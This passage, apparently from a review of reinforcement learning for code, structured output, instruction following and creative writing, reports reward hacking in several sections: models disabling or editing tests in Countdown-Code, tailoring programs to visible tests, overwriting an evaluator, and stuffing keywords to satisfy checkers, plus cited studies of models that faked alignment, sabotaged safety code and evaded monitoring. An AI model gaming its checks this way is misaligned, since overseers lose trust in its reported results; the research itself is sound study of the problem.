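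He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o describe flawed solutions to each problem and write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail. GPT-4o also wrote generators for ordinary random inputs and, for each problem, a program that rejects invalid inputs. The expected outputs came from correct human solutions, which had to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The process cost about 23 cents per problem.

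The new tests and those of TACO, an existing dataset, were both run on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct that the contests' own judges had marked as correct or incorrect. Of the programs that passed TACO's tests, 61% were correct on average, compared with 79% of those that passed the new tests. At the highest difficulty level, the figures were 18% and 56%.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. Each run used an all-or-nothing reward. The table gives the results on 105 new problems. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts was right.

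| Qwen3-4B | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With one attempt, the model trained on TACO's tests did slightly worse than the untrained model, but the scores in that column span only 2.5 points, or fewer than three problems. The gap with ten attempts is larger, at eight problems. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was one run per set of tests and the SQL experiments above showed how much results can vary between seeds.

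Even if the effect is real, wrong programs that passed the tests may not be its cause. In the comparison above, TACO's tests also rejected 21% of the correct programs, while the new tests rejected 8%, so the new tests both accepted fewer wrong programs and rejected fewer correct ones. The new tests also replaced a much worse suite than Zhang's did. By Zhang's count, roughly 93% of the programs that passed MBPP's original tests were correct, so there was less to gain from replacing those tests.

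### Tests that the policy can change

In both of these experiments the policy could only submit a program. Coding agents often work inside a project where the tests are ordinary files that they may be able to edit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation on a small scale. The model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It receives one file with the numbers and another with the test, and it can change both. It earns the reward if the test passes, whether it solved the problem or tampered with the files.

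Because the underlying task is arithmetic, a separate program can check whether the model solved the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues did not use the result of this check in training. When they trained eight ordinary models with GRPO, only two learned to tamper, and the other six got better at arithmetic.

They then gave those six models examples to imitate first, as developers commonly do. The examples were 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, filtered to keep only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by tampering, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

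That 1.2% was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B start tampering within 100 training steps, and tampering reached 80% to 90% of their answers during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered in 96% of its answers. As it tampered, it became less able to solve the problems honestly. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples and almost never tampered, and two smaller models tampered in fewer than 20% of their answers.

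The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without any examples, changed the problem into one it could solve.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave three trained models problems from HumanEval, each with up to three visible tests, and counted the programs that passed only because they were tailored to those tests. Their share of passing programs rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain increases this large. The training had not involved this kind of cheating, which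 suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to disable one test.

### Attempts to stop the tampering

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought tampering below 20%, but they differed in how well the model then solved the real problems:

| Remedy | Effect on honest solutions |
|---|---|
| Remove the tampered examples before training | Best result, about 78% solved |
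| Reduce the reward for tampering | Recovered and kept improving |
| Add a mild instruction not to change the tests | Levelled off near 40% |
| Add a strict instruction not to change the tests | Fell to zero |
| Ask for tampering during training only | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The last remedy, inoculation prompting, uses training prompts that ask the model to tamper. The idea is that the model will associate tampering with the request and stop once the request is removed.

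The reduced reward can fail to discourage tampering because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. A tampered answer still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, while an honest failure earned 0. If a group of eight contains one tampered answer and seven honest failures, the tampered answer's advantage is +2.65 at any of these rewards, the same as a real solution would get in its place. The reduced reward discourages tampering only if the group also contains an honest success or the tampered answer earns no more than a failure.

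Preventing tampering is simpler than removing tampered examples. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the tests in files that the policy can't write to and checking for unexpected changes. Removing tampered examples requires someone to check the true result for every example, though only once, before training starts.

### From coding shortcuts to other misconduct

Learning to cheat on tests may also affect how a model behaves outside programming. Khalifa and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), a study of Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding benchmarks. In unrelated settings, these models later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

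A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, describes a large model trained on 80 environments from real development work that were known to be hackable. In simulated evaluations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It behaved well in evaluations without a clear grader, so its misconduct seems to depend on having a reward to obtain, and such evaluations would miss the problem. Because the developers chose the environments for their flaws, the study shows that such training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often ordinary training does.

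Neither Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic experiment nor Zhang's tested for misconduct of this kind. Zhang points out that the wrong MBPP programs were honest attempts with bugs. Rewarding a buggy median function may teach a model some bad programming, but there is no obvious reason it would teach the model to deceive anyone.

### Honest mistakes and general shortcuts

The main difference between the harmless and harmful cases is whether the same behaviour earns rewards on many tasks. A median function that mishandles lists of even length earns an undeserved reward only when the median task comes up and its tests miss the error. The update makes that mistake more likely but doesn't change how the policy handles tasks about dates or prime numbers. Disabling a test earns a reward on every task in the environment, so each training batch pushes the policy further toward doing it.

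Whether the policy finds the shortcut depends on its existing tendencies, as the Countdown-Code models showed, and on how hard it is to earn the reward by solving the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it stopped trying, but it later succeeded, most readily when rewards for solving the task were scarce. Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems.

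Slow contest programs probably fall between the two. Trying every possibility is an honest but general approach, and it passes on any problem whose tests use only small inputs. A policy trained on such tests could learn to use it by default. That might explain why test quality seemed to matter more for He and colleagues than for Zhang, although neither experiment tested this.

For a developer, a single flaw shared by every task is therefore more urgent than a handful of weak tests. As in the arithmetic experiments above, an error rate measured before training may not reveal such a flaw. The Countdown-Code models that later tampered most did so in almost none of their answers at the start.

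### What tests leave out

Even a complete set of tests would check only what a program does on the inputs it receives, not whether a colleague could understand the program, extend it or put it safely on the internet. For example, a login function can accept every correct password, reject every wrong one and still store the passwords in plain text.

As with the redundant SQL joins, training discourages such flaws only if they tend to occur in programs that fail. Training may therefore improve readability, because muddled programs tend to contain more bugs, but it may not improve security, because insecure programs often work.

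Developers can turn some of these qualities into tests. He and colleagues tested speed by adding inputs on which slow programs time out. Developers can also test security by sending a program hostile input or searching its code for functions known to be unsafe, but these checks cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Readability is even harder to test because experienced programmers disagree about it.

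Another approach is to learn the missing standards from code that people have written. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) supplements the test result with a second reward learned from human demonstrations. This reward favours answers that resemble the demonstrations, so a program that passes the tests in an unnatural way should earn less. A stronger KL penalty can also keep a policy's answers closer to human ones, but it limited how much the policy improved on the task.

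The method worked well on Countdown-Code, even though 10% of the demonstrations included tampering. A policy trained on the test result alone quickly learned to exploit it. With the added reward, the policy solved almost as many problems as one trained on the true result, and it rarely tampered. This is encouraging for preventing shortcuts, but an arithmetic puzzle can't show whether the policy would write more readable or more secure programs. The learned reward also depends on the habits of the people who wrote the demonstrations. If most of them didn't validate their inputs, the reward wouldn't penalize a program for the same omission.

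## Training experiments with schema validation and instruction constraints

Of the four task types, schema validation and instruction constraints have the most dependable checkers. SQL and code are checked with reference queries and test suites that are often wrong or incomplete, while a program that looks for a required field or counts words is rarely wrong. But such a program checks only the form of an answer. In the experiments below, rewarding form reliably improved form but improved content much less, and one policy learned to satisfy its instructions with useless answers.

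### What a schema can check

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields with values. A JSON Schema can specify the required fields, their types and limits on their values, such as a minimum length. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes validation in two steps. First, a parser tries to read the text and fails if, say, a bracket is missing. Then a standard library compares each field with the schema.

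Suppose a policy has to copy the data from a scanned invoice for 100 euros plus 20 euros tax. The schema requires the supplier and the date as text, and the net amount, tax and total as numbers. The policy writes:

```
{"supplier": "Lindqvist", "date": "2026-03-02", "net": 100, "tax": 20, "total": 102}
```

All five fields are present and have the right type, so the answer passes, although the total should be 120. If the policy had written the correct total in quotation marks, the answer would have failed, because quotation marks turn the number into text.

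JSON Schema cannot require that one field be the sum of two others. A developer could add a line of code that checks the sum, which would catch the 102. But the check would still accept a net amount of 10, tax of 2 and a total of 12, even if the invoice showed different amounts. Catching that error requires a reference answer, which somebody has to produce for every invoice.

In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' output fits a schema and whether its content is correct. They gave models about 1,800 images, such as menus, documents and charts, each with a schema to fill in. The best model in their comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced valid output 97.7% of the time, but it got only 73.1% of the fields right and completed only 18.9% of the tasks without an error. The last figure is probably too low, because the scoring sometimes marks a correct description wrong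 for being worded differently.

### Four rewards for structured data

Four training experiments give content very different weights in the reward. Lu and colleagues' reward uses no reference answers. They considered a pass-or-fail check too sparse, since one missing bracket fails a long and otherwise correct answer. Their validator instead scores an answer by the share of its tokens that are correct under the schema. If the text can't be parsed, the validator splits it at the error and checks the rest. They add a score from a reward model updated throughout training and use PPO instead of GRPO.

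*RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) calculates the reward by adding five scores. An answer earns 1 point if its JSON can be parsed, 1 point if it has all the required fields, up to 0.4 for being in a labelled code block, and up to 0.5 for sharing words with a reference answer. The fifth score is a small deduction for unsuitable length. The maximum is therefore 2.9 points, of which 2.4 are for format.

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, compare the answer with a reference instead of checking it against the schema. Their main reward is the average of two numbers, the share of fields that match and the ratio of the shorter text's length to the longer's. An answer of the right length therefore scores 0.5 even if every value is wrong. A separate reward depends on whether the policy puts its reasoning and its answer between the right tags.

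Feng and colleagues use both a reference and the schema:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if the text is not valid JSON} \\ 1.0 \times f^2 & \text{if it also fits the schema} \\ 0.8 \times f^2 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the reference's fields that the answer gets right. Squaring it makes each additional correct field worth more than the one before. With five fields, the first correct field adds 0.04 and the fifth adds 0.36.

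The table shows the reward each method would give to the invoice with the wrong total and to a second answer, which has all five values right but adds a currency field that the schema forbids. In the row for Hu and Wu, each value counts as one word.

| Reward | Perfect answer | Wrong total | Forbidden extra field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain schema validation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lu and colleagues, validator only | 1 | 1 | below 1 |
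| Hu and Wu | 2.90 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

For someone paying an invoice, a wrong total is worse than an extra field, and only Feng and colleagues' reward clearly reflects this. Their formula has a gap too, because $f$ doesn't fall when the policy invents fields. Invented fields reduce the reward by at most a fifth, and not at all if the schema allows extra fields.

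The reward weights matter less under GRPO than they appear to in the table. Once all the rollouts in a group are valid, their form scores are equal and cancel out, and GRPO scales up the remaining differences in content scores. In Hu and Wu's training, validity rose quickly in the first 100 steps, and content improved more gradually afterwards. A reward mostly for form can therefore still improve content, as long as part of it depends on a reference answer.

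### Whether content improved along with form

Two of the experiments compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In the table, "valid" is the share of answers that fit their schema. The GSM8K rows give accuracy on school mathematics problems that the model had to answer in JSON.

| Model and measure | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
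| Feng and colleagues, 3B: valid | 58.7% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| Feng and colleagues, 3B: correct fields | 45.6% | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B: valid | 36.5% | 79.7% | 60.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B: GSM8K | 95.9% | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.2 3B: valid | 28.5% | 72.5% | 56.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.2 3B: GSM8K | 81.0% | 84.2% | 82.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised validity by 13 to 44 points. The changes in content were much smaller and went in both directions. Lu and colleagues' validator doesn't check whether an answer is true, so their result is unsurprising. But Feng and colleagues' reward depends mainly on correct fields, and training with it raised validity by 13.3 points and correct fields by only 1.5. They used mirror descent policy optimization, so GRPO might have done better or worse.

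The two studies reached different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning, probably because they had different examples to train on. Feng and colleagues had answers written by much stronger models, and they suspect that a 3B model learns more from those than from its own attempts. After they fine-tuned the model on 50,000 such answers, adding reinforcement learning raised validity by only 0.8 points and correct fields by 0.4. Lu and colleagues had no such supply because neither the automatic generators nor the prompted models they tried could produce enough valid JSON for complicated schemas. Reinforcement learning needs only the schema, so it is most useful where good examples are scarce.

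Lu and colleagues also tested the parts of their method in short runs with the 3B model. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, validity rose from 28.5% to 31.2%. The finer reward raised it to 35.6%. Letting the model write comments about each field before filling it in raised it more, to 44.9%.

The other two experiments are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model matched 62.4% of fields on average, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for the full DeepSeek-R1. But they fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples after the GRPO stage and give no score for the model between the two stages, so it is unclear how much GRPO contributed.

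Hu and Wu's 4B model produced valid JSON 92.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a fine-tuned version, and its content score was 84.5% compared with 80.0%. They also tested the effect of removing one part of the reward at a time. Without the point for required fields, 90.5% of the answers were still valid JSON, but the share with the right structure fell from 89.7% to 45.6%, which shows how closely the policy follows what the reward scores. They never removed the reward for content, so the cause of the 4.5-point gain in content remains unclear. The study also reports results for a PPO baseline that it later lists as missing, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

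### When constrained decoding replaces training

A developer can often get valid JSON without training. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Constrained decoding sets this probability to zero for tokens that would break the schema. If the schema requires `total` to be a number, for example, the model can write a digit after `"total":` but not a quotation mark. Tools such as Outlines convert the schema in advance into a table of states, each listing the tokens that may follow.

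When Hu and Wu applied Outlines to their untrained 4B model, all of its answers were valid, compared with 92.1% after reinforcement learning. With Outlines, the model generated only 15 tokens per second instead of about 91. That slowdown may not be typical, since Lu and colleagues mention newer tools that do the same work more efficiently.

Requiring a model to answer in a set structure can make the content less accurate. Feng and colleagues compared six commercial models on about 1,200 of their tasks, with the provider's structured-output mode and with ordinary instructions. All six got fewer fields right in the structured mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. The structured mode also didn't guarantee valid output. It raised the share of valid outputs from 92.4% to 99.7% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 99.7% to 95.0% for GPT-5 and slightly for both Gemini models.

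Training for validity alone is therefore unnecessary if the developer controls how the model generates text and the decoding tool supports the schema. Many schemas are unsupported, however. Feng and colleagues had to leave out about a third of their benchmark to find tasks that both OpenAI's and Google's modes could handle.

A grammar also can't enforce every rule. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, a field must, according to its description, contain the words "penguin dog cat" in base64, which encodes text using a small set of characters. The decoder can restrict the field to those characters, but it can't make the model encode the right words unless the decoder already has the answer. Training can still help with such rules, and with content in general, but the checker then has to test for the right value as well as the right form.

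### How a program checks an instruction

Constraints on prose are harder to enforce during generation. A request for at least 300 words doesn't rule out any next word until the answer is about to end, so the model has to plan for the length. Training is therefore better suited to these constraints than to schemas.

The usual test is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 25 constraint templates, such as "mention this word at least N times". Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that a short Python function checks each constraint, for instance by counting words or searching for a keyword. The strict score applies the function to the whole answer. The loose score first removes the opening or closing line and some formatting marks, because a polite introduction could otherwise make a correct answer fail.

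By 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. To see whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the 25 in IFEval, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFBench, which has 58 new ones. One requires a response to have two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. They attached the constraints to 300 previously unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

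### Learning constraints in general

Pyatkin and colleagues then used GRPO to find out what kind of training carries over to unfamiliar constraints. They wrote 29 training constraints, separate from the 58 in IFBench, and combined them with those from IFEval. Their main starting point was Tulu 3's 8B model before its RLVR stage. Training raised its score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which tests constraints absent from training.

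Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though the test prompts contain at most three. A policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. But training on a range wider than the tested one worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

Some skills also transferred between types of constraint. The policy still scored about 90% on IFEval with no training on letter case or formats. Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt performance the most.

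The training method mattered less for unfamiliar constraints than for familiar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. They used the same prompts and checking functions for both. When training started from the Tulu 3 model, the GRPO version scored 89.7% on IFEval and the DPO version 79.7%. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts.

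Letting the model reason before answering may have helped more. Models trained directly from their pretrained state, with a prompt that encouraged reasoning, scored 47% to 54% on IFBench, compared with 45% to 46% for models that had already been through other training. The reasoning runs also allowed much longer answers and had no KL penalty, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

### Instructions with many constraints

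Prompts with five or six constraints are useful for training, but a policy rarely meets all of them at once. If it meets each of six constraints 70% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all six in only about 12% of its answers. With an all-or-nothing reward, more than a third of groups of eight answers would then contain no success and provide no training signal.

Pyatkin and colleagues instead add up the rewards for the individual constraints. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) object in *Replay Failures as Successes* that such totals are ambiguous. Suppose one answer has the right length and keywords but ignores the instructions on paragraphs and capital letters, while another does the opposite. Both meet two of the four constraints and get the same reward, so the update can't favour what each did right. An answer that meets three constraints also gets a higher reward than one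 that meets only the fourth, so the policy may learn to neglect the fourth.

The method changes the prompt to fit the answer. If an answer meets four of six constraints, the method deletes the other two from the prompt and treats the answer as a success for the shorter prompt. The original prompt-answer pair stays in the training data as a failure. Comparing the two pairs teaches the policy which constraints it missed, even though the reward is still only 0 or 1.

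The policy writes six answers to each prompt, and the method selects two failures to reuse. Early in training, the method favours answers the policy was uncertain about, to keep the examples diverse. Later, it increasingly favours answers that met more of the constraints. The policy wrote each answer for the original, longer prompt, so the update has to correct for the change of prompt. It divides the answer's probability under the new prompt by its probability under the original prompt when the policy wrote it.

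This method works only when the developer can remove a requirement without changing the rest of the task, which is easy with a word limit but not with a missing condition in a SQL query. It also can't make up for a weak check. If an answer meets four constraints by repeating keywords, the method will reuse it as a success.

### Answers that satisfy only the checker

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The answer must have at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. Their trained policy responded with a long string of the keywords, repeated in bold type, and never mentioned flowers or prices.

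The checking functions worked correctly in this case, so a better word counter would not have helped. The reward didn't include the question itself, just as a word count doesn't measure the quality of the lighthouse story.

The policy also got worse at ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of another model, its score fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 rated the answers without seeing the constraints and preferred those from before training. That result is less worrying, since an answer with every fifth word in French will look odd without the instruction that asked for it.

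To repair the damage, they added a preference reward from a model trained on general answer quality. An answer that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if its quality score was above 7 (about average) and lost 0.5 otherwise. Answers that met no constraint stayed at 0.

| Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
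| Constraints and preference reward | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6 |

The combination restored most of the quality but lost about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. Part of that loss may come from the training set-up, because the combined run sampled 8 answers per prompt and stopped after 1,100 steps, whereas the standard set-up sampled 16 and ran for about 2,000.

The combined reward can also encourage keyword stuffing. With a single constraint, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a string of keywords earns 0.5, and a good answer that misses it earns 0. If no answer in a group is both good and compliant, GRPO still reinforces the string of keywords, similarly to how it reinforced tampering in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with a reduced reward.

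A stronger KL penalty is another possible remedy, since Tulu 3's average score tended to fall as its developers weakened the penalty. But a stronger penalty would probably limit how well the policy learns the constraints.

### Code for counting and a judge for style

Many of the constraints that people set can't be checked by counting. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and an LLM judge to check everything else, such as whether the style is formal enough. Each checker gives 1 if the answer meets all of the constraints it covers and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The 22,000 training prompts have about six constraints each, and roughly 78% of the constraints need the judge. A language model wrote the checking code, and Peng and colleagues found almost no errors when they read through it.

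The division reflects what each checker does well. In a preliminary test, the checkers picked the better of two answers, where the worse one broke a single type of constraint. On countable constraints, code was correct 60.6% of the time and the judge, QwQ-32B, 31.5%. On style and content, code was correct 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. The low figures are probably due to ties, in which a checker gives both answers the same verdict and so picks neither.

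They then trained Tulu 3's fine-tuned model with GRPO, using different parts of the checker. CFBench is a second benchmark with a wider range of constraints.

| Reward during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code for countable constraints, judge for the rest | 84.5% | 72% |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| Judge only, countable constraints unchecked | 76.2% | 73% |
| Code only, other constraints unchecked | 74.7% | 59% |

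The model scored 68.4% on IFEval and 63% on CFBench before this training. The score fell from 84.5% to 76.2% when nothing checked the countable constraints. When the judge checked them, the score was 81.7%, so using code instead of the judge added only 2.8 points. That is surprisingly little, given how poorly the judge did on such constraints in the preliminary test.

The last row is a more serious problem for the rule. Training only on what code could check gave the worst results on both benchmarks, even IFEval, where a program checks every constraint. On CFBench, it left the model below its starting point. Peng and colleagues point out that code alone leaves more than three quarters of the constraints in their data unrewarded. The result therefore applies to mixed instructions like theirs. Pyatkin and colleagues trained only on countable constraints, and code alone worked well on IFEval.

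The judge has to be good, and running it takes a lot of compute. IFEval accuracy was 84.5% with QwQ-32B as the judge, but 76.9% with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason before its verdict. QwQ-32B ran on eight GPUs and took up about 80% of each training step's time. Peng and colleagues also trained a 7B judge on 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts. It needed only one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0%.

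Peng and colleagues' policy didn't lose quality the way Pyatkin and colleagues' did. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and a second model's fell only slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge may have prevented keyword stuffing, because a string of bold keywords would fail most constraints on style and content. But the comparison isn't fair, because Peng and colleagues started from models with low scores on this benchmark, which had less room to fall. The full Tulu 3 model, which has also had preference training, scores 39.9 in their evaluation. Running their method on a preference-trained model would show whether the judge preserves that model's quality.

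## Training experiments with creative writing and preference rewards

Only readers can tell whether the lighthouse story is good, although a program can check its length. A developer who wants better stories therefore has to base the reward on readers' choices, usually through a model trained to predict them. Several teams have trained policies this way, mostly with GRPO or a similar algorithm. In three of the experiments below, human readers preferred the trained policy's writing to the starting model's. Many of the other reported gains are based on judgments by language models, some of which are closely related to the reward.

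### How far readers agree

Two experts who answer the medal question separately will both get 9, but readers agree much less about the quality of fiction. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), three annotators compared 20 pairs of story continuations. Their Fleiss's kappa for overall quality was 0.21, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

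If both options are equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.21 means that two annotators agree on about 60% of pairs. If readers split in the same proportion on every pair, about 73% of them prefer the more popular text, so even a judge that always picked that text would match an individual reader only about 73% of the time. These pairs were unusually hard because they came from two very similar versions of one model, so the limit is probably higher for other pairs.

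Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from earlier studies. Five readers who rated suspense in 200 stories reached an agreement of 0.52 to 0.57 on a scale similar to kappa. Ratings of empathy in 1,056 stories had a reliability of only 0.34, even after averaging over the raters. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), the averaged ratings of three annotators had a reliability of 0.64 for how well a text worked as a narrative, but 0.36 for its logic. The annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a story began in calm or in disruption.

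### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn readers' choices between two texts into a preference reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. It gives each text a score $s$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A is chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

When two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers train a neural network to produce the scores by raising the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. Researchers call the network a scalar reward model because it outputs a single number.

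The formula places all texts on one scale and treats disagreement between readers as chance. If 60% of readers prefer one story and 40% prefer the other, the model learns a score gap of about 0.41, which doesn't capture that there may be two groups of readers with different tastes.

A scalar model can also learn to reward features that merely accompany good writing. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such biases, towards long answers and towards answers that end by explaining how well they meet the request. Such explanations made up about 22% of the average answer from a policy trained on a scalar model's score, compared with 10% for a model that had only imitated examples. Length bias can also favour shorter texts. The story experiment in *Right in the Right Way* uses Gemini as a judge and instructs it not to prefer a story merely because it is shorter.

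### A judge that writes a critique

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba replaced the scalar model with a pairwise generative reward model. This language model reads two texts, writes principles for judging them, criticizes both, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The reward depends only on how the two scores compare.

Jia and colleagues had about 200,000 preference pairs, including 30,000 for writing. They kept about 10,000 of the writing pairs, those where a scalar model gave the preferred text a high score and a clear lead, so the judge they trained probably picked up some of that model's biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote example critiques, and they kept the ones that chose the preferred text in both orders of presentation. They then trained the judge with GRPO. It earned 1 point for scoring the preferred text at least 2 higher than the other, a fraction of a point for a smaller lead, and −1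 for scoring it lower.

The judge's training is RLVR in the strict sense, because a program compares the judge's verdict with a stored answer. It also produced empty groups late in training, when the verdicts for more than 95% of the prompts were either all correct or all incorrect, and Jia and colleagues had to stop early.

The judge can only compare, so the policy needs something to be compared with. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), takes it from the policy's own group of rollouts:

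1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example 16.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the temporary reference.
3. The judge compares every answer with the reference. An answer that wins gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1.
4. If nearly all the answers win or nearly all lose, the algorithm discards the group. With 16 answers, it keeps groups in which 4 to 12 win.

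BRPO doesn't divide by a standard deviation. An answer's expected advantage depends on how many others it would beat. For example, the fourth best of 16 beats 12 of the other 15 and loses to 3, so its advantage averages +0.6 over those 15 possible references. The reference improves along with the policy because it comes from the current group, whereas a fixed reference would soon become too easy to beat.

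### A less accurate judge and a better writer

On 1,036 pairs of creative and cultural writing, mostly in Chinese, the pairwise judge picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time. The scalar model, which had far more training data, did so 64.7% of the time. Even so, training with the pairwise judge produced the better policy. The table gives scores on WritingBench, a public benchmark that a language model grades, and on 211 requests from users. Jia and colleagues scored the answers to the user requests with a separate reward model, trained on human preferences among answers to those same requests.

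| Model | WritingBench | Users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained with scalar model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained with pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned, then scalar model and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned, then pairwise judge and BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy in the second row had begun to write gibberish, but it got the highest WritingBench score. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have released the worst of the trained models.

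Random errors can't explain this result. If a judge errs at random and is right with probability $q$, the signal is multiplied by $2q-1$, which is 0.15 for the pairwise judge and 0.29 for the scalar model, so the policy should have learned about twice as fast from the scalar model. The scalar model's errors must have been ones that the policy could learn to trigger, as in the arithmetic experiments with the word "python". However, Jia and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the judge, so some of the improvement may be due to BRPO.

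### What human readers preferred

Jia and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to 166 requests, but only for the models that began with fine-tuning. The strongest evidence from human readers comes from *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), by Li, Lei and colleagues, another Alibaba team. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories from an outline and character profiles, using a pairwise judge and, like Jia and colleagues, a random answer from each group as the reference. Annotators then compared the model's stories with others on 300 new prompts.

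| Pairwise-trained policy compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: its fine-tuned starting point | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Jia and colleagues: scalar-reward training | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| Li and colleagues: its fine-tuned starting point | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Li and colleagues: scalar-reward training | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Li and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

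Both teams' policies clearly beat their starting points, but the advantage over scalar rewards is less certain. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, that advantage comes from 28 wins and 18 losses. If readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

Li and colleagues' lead is much larger, and it persisted when they changed only the reward model, with a win rate of 62.7%. But their scalar model was a weak baseline. On 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, it agreed with the labels 54.1% of the time, only slightly above chance, while the pairwise judge agreed 68.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 62.0% of the time without special training.

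It is also unclear whose preferences the judge learned. The study's main text describes more than 4,000 training pairs labelled by screenwriters, plus pairs on which several language models agreed, but an appendix attributes the preference data to language models.

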